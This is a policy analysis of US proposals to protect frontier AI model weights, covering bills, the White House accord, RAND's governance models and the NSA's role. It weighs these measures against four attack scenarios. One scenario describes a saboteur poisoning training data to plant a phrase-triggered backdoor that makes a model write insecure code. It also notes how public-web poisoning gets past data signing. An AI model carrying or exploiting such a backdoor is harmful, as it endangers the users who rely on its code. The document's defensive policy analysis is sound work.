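- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce office that tests frontier models, would have developed voluntary standards against model extraction, tampering and supply-chain attacks. It would also have published tools against data poisoning by foreign competitors.
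- Another section supported the people who maintain critical open-source software, the kind of program an attacker used in the xz case.
- Whistleblowers would have had protection against retaliation, which could matter to an engineer who knew that managers were hiding a breach.

The federal report is the most regrettable loss. Outsiders don't know how well any developer protects its weights, and the Under Secretary would have to write minimum requirements in six months without a survey of current practice. The sponsors seem to have cut these provisions for procedural reasons, not because anyone objected to them. Capitol Releases' *What They're Saying* describes the new bill as an update of the draft's Commerce-focused portions, and a narrower bill needs approval from fewer committees.

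Axios reports that the draft also gave CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI, appropriates nothing, and lets the Under Secretary collect fees only for running the register of developers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises this lack of funding, and doubts that a new office would do better than CAISI, which has recently lost senior people. An office without funds could hardly license verifiers, write three sets of rules in 180 days and review incident reports from the companies with the best engineers in the field. Congress could fund the office through a separate spending law, but the bill doesn't guarantee this.

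### Other federal bills

Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), whose text dates from June, contains no security requirements, but it would be more useful than the FRONTIER Act for learning about attacks. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models it covers based on their capabilities instead of computing power, and developers would have seven days to report incidents.

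Developers would have to report both successful thefts of weights and attempts that they judged had "a credible prospect" of succeeding. They would also have to report thefts that failed only by luck. Suppose an intruder reached a developer's storage system but gave up because his own server crashed. The developer's defences would have failed, and the government would learn about it before a more competent intruder tried. The "credible prospect" test would exclude routine password guessing, but the company would decide which attempts meet it, and may prefer not to look vulnerable.

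| | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Proposed | Proposed |
| Duty to secure weights | Publish and follow a framework for unreleased weights | The same for all nonpublic weights, with federal minimum requirements | None |
| Successful theft | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable | Reportable |
| Failed attempt | Not reportable | Reportable if the intruder gained access to the weights | Reportable if it had a credible prospect of success |
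| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 7 days, or sooner for imminent or ongoing danger |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $2 million per violation per day |

Moran's bill encourages candour by limiting how a report can be used. Nobody could use it as evidence against the developer in court, and the government could not use it to regulate or punish the developer, except for failing to report. The Secretary could share it with intelligence agencies and the police. But if a report revealed that a developer kept its best model on a poorly guarded server, the government could warn the developer but might not be able to order a change. The bill does let agencies use a report to prevent a risk to national security, though a court would have to decide how broad that exception is.

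The two bills would work well together. The FRONTIER Act could supply the security duty and the shorter deadline for reporting actual thefts, and Moran's bill could add the reporting of attempted thefts and a route for reports to reach the intelligence agencies.

The American AI Security Act, proposed in September 2026, would have the NSA review models before release. The NSA knows more than the Commerce Department about what a hostile intelligence service could do with a model, and a mandatory review could delay the release of one that was too dangerous. But the review comes late as a defence against theft, because the weights exist from the first day of training and a thief can take them months before the developer asks permission to release the model. The NSA might never see a model that the developer doesn't release. If reviewers needed their own copy of the weights, that copy would be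 another target for theft.

An earlier Senate bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, avoided some of these problems. Mitt Romney and a bipartisan group of senators introduced it in December 2024. It would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, required developers to follow cybersecurity standards while building frontier models, and had the office review their safeguards before deployment. The bill expired with that Congress two weeks later. The FRONTIER Act keeps the idea of a specialised office but replaces permission before release with published frameworks, outside verifiers and emergency orders, which developers find easier to accept.

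### The voluntary alternative

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 instead asks some AI companies to give the government 30 days to review frontier models before release, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. Companies may decline. The review is mainly meant to find dangerous abilities, so a model could pass even if its weights were stored on a server that a competent criminal could break into. Presidential Memorandum 11, issued three days later, offered willing companies help with security.

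A broader set of promises followed on 29 September in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI). On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

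So the auditors are due a month before the standards. They could spend January learning how a company works, but they can't do a thorough audit until they know what to measure. Whether the accord improves weight security also depends on the standards. "Internal controls" could include limits on who can copy a model, or could mean little more than a clear chain of responsibility.

The accord's great advantage over the FRONTIER Act is speed. Under the accord, companies are hiring auditors this month, while a large developer would not need its first audit under the Act until December 2027, even if Congress enacted it tomorrow. But a company can withdraw from the accord or do the minimum, and no court can fine it for that. The accord also doesn't cover a well-funded developer that never signed it.

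### Should the duties be binding?

The economic case for a binding duty is that a developer bears only part of the cost of a theft. For example, a security measure might cost $50 million and cut the chance of a model being stolen by five percentage points. If a theft would cost the developer $400 million in lost business, the measure is worth $20 million to the developer, and a company that cares only about profit won't buy it. If the same theft would also do $2 billion of harm to everyone else, the measure is worth $120 million to the country. Competition between developers makes this underinvestment in security worse.

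Supporters of the voluntary approach can reply that developers have strong reasons to protect what may be their most valuable asset, and that many already do more than the law requires. The leading companies seem to take security more seriously than they did in 2024. But Anthropic acknowledged in February that stopping advanced states would take more investment than it had made, and it recommends RAND's fourth security level for the whole industry. If a company is waiting for its rivals to act too, a common rule can solve that problem.

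A better argument against binding duties is that nobody knows yet what the rules should be. RAND's experts disagreed even about the basic measures for stopping states, and a law that required the wrong measures would take engineers away from the right ones. The Pentagon's suspension of part of its contractor certification programme is a reason for caution. The FRONTIER Act partly meets this objection by leaving the details to regulations that the Under Secretary reviews every year. This approach would be more convincing if the office had money to hire people who could write the regulations well.

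The case for making incident reports compulsory is stronger than the case for any particular security standard, because Congress could require reports without first agreeing on the best defences. A company whose weights have been stolen has strong commercial reasons to keep quiet, so a voluntary system will miss the incidents that matter most. A serious objection is that compulsory reports make companies defensive, but Moran's bill shows how to reduce this problem by keeping reports out of court.

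Critics of the voluntary approach also point to how the government has acted without a law. After the shutdown of Fable 5, LawAI, a group that studies AI and the law, argued that Congress needed to address the national security risks of advanced AI openly and on a sound legal footing. It called the June draft the best federal attempt so far, but advised against passing it unless its limits on state law were narrowed and its federal powers strengthened. Companies would also benefit from a law, because a developer with published duties and a right to a hearing can plan its work better than one that may receive a government letter without warning.

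### Where the bill stands

Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The narrower FRONTIER Act has been better received. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft, now supports the bill. Capitol Releases quotes Trahan's appeal for Congress to act "before the next major incident". TechNet, which represents technology executives, agrees that the country needs a federal framework for evaluating national security risks.

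LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced. It was still in committee in early September, despite Subramanyam's push for a markup that month, and the House does not appear to have voted on it since.

According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026), Democrats will control both chambers from January, and the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. If the bill expires before then, a new version might be stricter with developers and leave more room for state laws. It would still need either the signature of a president who has so far preferred voluntary agreements or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

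## How the approaches fare against the same attacks

The measures described so far protect different things at different stages of an attack, so testing them all against the same four attacks shows more about how well they would work than comparing their clauses does. In these attacks, an employee copies design documents, a foreign intelligence service steals an unreleased model's weights, a foreign company distils a public model, and a saboteur alters training data. The employee and the saboteur are the hardest to deal with.

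### RAND's four models

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, sort security policies by what makes a company follow them. They describe four models:

- **Government-enforced standards.** Congress gives a Commerce Department office the power to set security standards for high-risk developers, inspect them and fine them.
- **Authorisation for federal use.** A developer must meet security standards before federal agencies can use its models.
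- **Industry certification.** Developers form a consortium that sets standards, hires auditors and publicly withdraws certificates from members that fall short.
- **Self-regulation with government help.** Companies choose their own security, and the government offers technical standards, intelligence, test attacks and staff screening.

The table gives RAND's ratings, with the closest American measure added in the last column.

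| Model | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry | Closest measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium | Section 1513 (enacted, rules unwritten) |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low | White House accord, loosely |
| Self-regulation with help | Low | Low | Low | Section 6601 and Presidential Memorandum 11 |

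The FRONTIER Act is milder than RAND's version of enforced standards, under which developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to show that they could keep out state attackers. Government hackers would test their defences, and fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million. Sanctions and export controls don't fit any of the four models, because sanctions punish the thief and export controls restrict where an owner may send its technology.

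The ratings are informed judgements. Mitch and colleagues interviewed 17 people, few of them current employees of AI developers, and found too little public data on existing regimes to say which ones produce the best security. They rated the burden on industry in words and gave no overall dollar cost, so a "high" burden could mean tens of millions a year or billions.

### What other industries learned

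The precedents are American security rules for chemical plants, nuclear reactors, the electricity grid, patient records, payment cards and government contractors. They give little support to purely voluntary rules. Electricity companies set up voluntary reliability standards after a huge blackout in 1965, but some companies didn't fully follow them. Congress made such standards enforceable in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

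Companies also judge their own compliance poorly. When the health department began auditing healthcare organisations without waiting for complaints, it found that many lacked basic protection for electronic records. Defence contractors used to certify their own security, and a 2019 audit found that some did not require a second factor at login.

Outside checks work only if there are enough competent checkers. Some of the scanning tools used to certify payment-card security missed known flaws, so insecure companies got certificates. The number of investigators enforcing patient privacy fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose. Delays in the federal programme for approving cloud services led some agencies to use unapproved ones.

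AI should be easier to oversee than patient privacy in one respect. The patient-privacy rules cover more than a million organisations, but there are only a few frontier developers, so inspectors could get to know each one well.

### An employee copies design documents

All four attacks involve a hypothetical developer that sells one model to the Pentagon and the public and keeps a stronger one for its own research. This section generously assumes that Congress has passed the pending bills as written, the Pentagon has finished its contract rules, and the Commerce Department has revived its 2025 control on model weights. None of this had happened by early December 2026.

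An engineer copies documents explaining how the developer trained the stronger model and plans to take them to a private company in Shanghai. NSA guidance might have persuaded the developer to give fewer people access to them. But Section 6601 requires defensive strategies only for cyber threats, so the agency's guidance need not address dishonest employees. The Pentagon's rules would protect the documents only if the developer had used the same methods to build the model it sold to the Pentagon. The security duty in the FRONTIER Act covers only weights, as did the 2025 export rule, apart from its conditions for data centres abroad.

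While the engineer is copying, only the developer's monitoring can stop him. Afterwards, prosecutors could charge him, and the Senate's intelligence bill would make an espionage charge easier to prove. The State Department could sanction the Shanghai company, as it did Linwei Ding's company. But the FRONTIER Act would not require the developer to report the theft, so rivals whose employees have similar offers from Shanghai might never hear of it.

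### A state intruder copies an unreleased model

The FRONTIER Act would do the most to prevent a foreign intelligence service from breaking into the research network and copying the stronger model's weights, because its security plans and yearly audits cover internal models. Its effectiveness would depend on how demanding the Commerce Department makes the minimum requirements.

The Pentagon's contract rules probably wouldn't cover this model, because the Pentagon hasn't bought it. Mitch and colleagues point out that agencies can currently use frontier models through government-approved cloud services, so a developer can sell to the government without applying the full set of controls to the systems where it builds its models.

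The NSA could also test the developer's defences, if the developer agreed. Government red teams can use classified intelligence to imitate Chinese or Russian hackers. They can also run longer tests. One federal team spent eight months on a single civilian agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three months.

Washington would have little time to help once the attack began. In 2025, intruders took an average of 29 minutes to spread from the first computer they entered to others, down from hours in 2018, according to figures former NSA director Paul Nakasone cited in a talk (Otto 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*). A warning would have to arrive before the break-in. The Senate's proposed threat-sharing pilot could provide one, and this developer would qualify because it sells to the Pentagon.

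The FRONTIER Act would give the developer 72 hours after discovering the theft to report it. Chip controls would limit how many copies of the model the thief could run. Sanctions would have little effect on an intelligence service, but they could hurt a company that built a product from the stolen weights, if investigators could trace the product back to them.

### A foreign firm distils a public model

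The sanctions bills target attacks in which a Chinese company opens thousands of false accounts and trains its own model on the public model's answers. The prospect of losing access to American chips and investors might deter a large company, and the government could impose penalties months after the attack.

During the campaign, the developer has to find and close the accounts used for copying. NSA advisories can help by describing how copiers disguise their requests, and the bill from Senators Schiff and Banks would let developers warn one another. The Pentagon could require defences against distillation, but these would achieve little unless they also covered the version the developer sells to the public.

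The FRONTIER Act would not require a report when someone copies a model through its API, because the copier never reaches the weights. The 2025 export rule put no new limits on API use. Chip controls would still make it more expensive to train the copy.

### A saboteur alters training data

A foreign agent could break into a developer's data store and change a few thousand documents so that the next model writes insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. The NSA's 2025 advice on data security works well against this attack, because a developer that had digitally signed the original files could detect the changes before training. Signatures would not help if the agent had instead planted the same text on public websites, because the developer would collect and sign the poisoned version.

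NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page defines AI security as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", and includes damage to training data in the agency's remit. But the centre's stated purpose is to help national security systems and defence contractors, which might exclude a developer with no government work.

Section 1513 lists data poisoning, so the Pentagon's rules should protect the data behind the model it buys. They would protect the stronger model too if both used the same data store. It is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act's duty to secure weights covers poisoned data. Neither the distillation bills nor an export control on weights addresses data poisoning. The 2025 rule's security conditions covered tampering, but only tampering with weights and training methods in approved data centres abroad.

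Sabotage is also hard to catch during training. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards do not sufficiently protect checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. It adds that ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the volume of data in an AI data centre, and that pausing a run to investigate wastes computing time. A developer with only a vague suspicion therefore has a financial reason to continue training.

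Once the developer finds the changes, it can return to an earlier checkpoint, and Senator Gillibrand's bill would require it to report the poisoned data.

### The results side by side

| Measure | Employee copies documents | State copies unreleased weights | Firm distils public model | Saboteur alters data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA guidance | Before: voluntary advice, if it covers insiders | Before: advice and test attacks. During: help only with early warning | Before and during: advice on spotting copiers | Before: good advice on signing data. After: advice on recovery |
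| Pentagon contract rules | Before: protection if the Pentagon's model uses the same methods | Probably none | Before: possible defences, if they cover the public version | Before: protection for the Pentagon model's data. After: a report, under Gillibrand's bill |
| Sanctions | After: penalties for a foreign company that benefits | After: the same, if investigators trace the copy | Before: some deterrence. After: penalties | Little |
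| Export control | Little | After: an extra criminal charge, and fewer chips to run copies | After: fewer chips to train the copy | Little |
| Developer duties (FRONTIER Act) | None | Before: security plan and audit. After: report within 72 hours | None | Unclear |

No measure protects well against the employee or the saboteur. Most don't cover an employee who steals a design document, because Congress has concentrated on model weights. Such a document is small, readable and useful without the weights. The main response is prosecution, which comes after the loss.

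Sabotage may be no better covered than theft, even though an enacted law names data poisoning. The Pentagon hasn't written the rules for that law, and they would apply only to models it buys. Reporting duties and penalties start only when someone discovers an attack, and a careful saboteur may never be discovered. Congress could strengthen protection against both theft and sabotage by adding training data, source code and design knowledge to the security and reporting clauses of the FRONTIER Act.

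The proposals address the theft of unreleased weights more fully than the other attacks, but nearly all of that protection depends on a bill that has not left committee. Until it passes, developers mostly decide for themselves how to protect their weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some have promised to guard against criminals and insiders, and others have made no public security commitments.

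### Who should pay

In the regimes RAND studied, companies bear most of the cost of compliance. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes that the government share the cost of SL5, guarantee purchases or build shared facilities, because companies have too little market incentive to pay for it. Private companies also cannot buy some of what SL5 requires, such as counterintelligence support.

The objection is that taxpayers would pay rich companies to guard their own property. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. On that trend, a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A $50 million security programme would add 5 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion run, which a leading developer can afford. SL5 would probably cost far more, because it requires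 new buildings and purpose-built hardware.

The government could reasonably pay for what only it can provide, such as intelligence, staff screening and test attacks by its own hackers, and companies could pay for the rest. Public money for buildings is harder to justify, except for models that would be dangerous in anyone else's hands. *Sovereign by necessity?* also points out that a determined state can always build last year's model, so spending heavily to protect an ageing model achieves little.

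IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* finds that designing security into a data centre is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and that the centres now being built are not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states.

### Whether the NSA has the people and the trust

Section 6601, the 2026 memorandum and several bills all assign work to the NSA. Nextgov's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025) reports that the agency lost about 2,000 people in 2025, or about 5 per cent of the 39,000 staff in a 2024 estimate. Intelligence Online's *En parallèle de sa réorganisation, la NSA relance ses embauches* (2026) reports that it has since resumed hiring. But it competes with the developers for the same specialists, and Nakasone said 13.5 per cent of the government's national security workforce could retire immediately.

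The NSA is also reorganising around five new centres, one of them for AI. In *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, Matishak (2026) reported in September that the fate of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center was unclear. That office houses the AI Security Center, so the people who have to write the Section 6601 guidance may change managers while writing it.

Giving the work to another agency would probably be worse. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models by attacking them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the obvious alternative, lost red-team staff in 2025.

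Trust is a separate problem. Mitch and colleagues expect developers to hesitate before letting government hackers into their networks, partly because any weakness the hackers found could invite more scrutiny. The NSA also wants to use the models for its own work. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), the agency's deputy director said in August that it wants access to "all the models", and the agency has tested how well Anthropic's Mythos finds weaknesses in Chinese and Russian networks.

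Still, developers already tell the NSA a good deal, which suggests that they don't distrust it completely. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately warned the agency in 2026 that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it.

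### Whether one agency should both advise and assess

A developer has to reveal its weaknesses to get good security advice, and it will reveal fewer of them if the adviser can also delay its products.

The NSA is already close to having both roles. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 requires it to run a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers then choose whether to offer those models for review before release. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes the critic Christopher Koopman as saying that developers can't decline the label. The NSA's director also decides when to share the test results with developers, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026).

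The agency may have more power in practice than the order gives it. VandeHei reports that it occasionally slows the release of models, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He approves of this close involvement but compares it to "a secret regulatory regime". A company has little chance to contest a decision based on a test it can't see.

Combining the roles has precedents. Inspectors of chemical plants helped managers write their security plans, and most of the regulators RAND studied seldom punished companies willing to fix their problems. An agency with both roles can also learn from its inspections which advice works. But those companies could read the standards they had to meet, while the NSA's benchmark is classified.

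The NSA's current tests measure what a model can do, not how well its developer protects it, which makes it easier to divide the work. The NSA could advise on defences and attack them in tests, while a Commerce Department office or a licensed verifier judged compliance with published rules. The NSA's detailed findings should go only to the developer at first, with a deadline for repairs. Otherwise the developer would still have a reason to keep testers away from its weakest systems.

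### Vetting and foreign researchers

Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government could help developers screen staff in sensitive jobs. A full security clearance would exclude foreign citizens, but a lighter background check could include them. The government would check for ties to foreign intelligence services and leave the decision to the employer. The agency that handles clearances would need new legal powers to do this, and it already has a backlog.

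Developers could more quickly submit names and receive a pass or fail. Chemical plants once checked staff against the government's terrorist watchlist this way, and the programme identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism.

Such checks are better at catching a planted agent than an employee who changes sides later. Google hired Ding in 2019, about three years before a Beijing company offered him a job, so a check at hiring would probably have found nothing. Continuous vetting, which searches criminal, financial and terrorism records, might also have missed the offer. Limits on copying documents would have applied to him throughout his employment, whatever his loyalties.

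Screening would also produce errors, because databases contain outdated and incomplete records. A mistaken "fail" could end a researcher's career without any explanation. If Congress authorised screening, it should let people appeal and limit the checks to those with access to model weights or the most valuable methods.

### How much security slows research

Methods for protecting finished models while they run are more advanced than methods for protecting models in development. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes how a developer could use proven technology to build a site for running models, with few outside connections, fixed software and tight limits on who may enter. RAND recommends such sites for national security and emergency work. Researchers who rewrite training code several times a day could not work in one, but the models still in development are those a state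 would most like to steal.

Developers are reluctant to accept the delay alone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind as emphasising that the whole field must adopt the fourth security level, which it recommends for automated AI research. In its framework, DeepMind treats harm to innovation as a reason for weaker security on less dangerous models. A common legal standard would solve this problem among American companies, but it would not slow Chinese developers, who could gain time while their American rivals rebuilt their systems.

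Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to develop the necessary hardware, software, staffing and buildings now, so that government and industry could adopt SL5 later if they needed it. The plan covers sabotage as well as theft, and it would replace guesses about lost productivity with measurements. Its weakness is that no developer would have to use the result.
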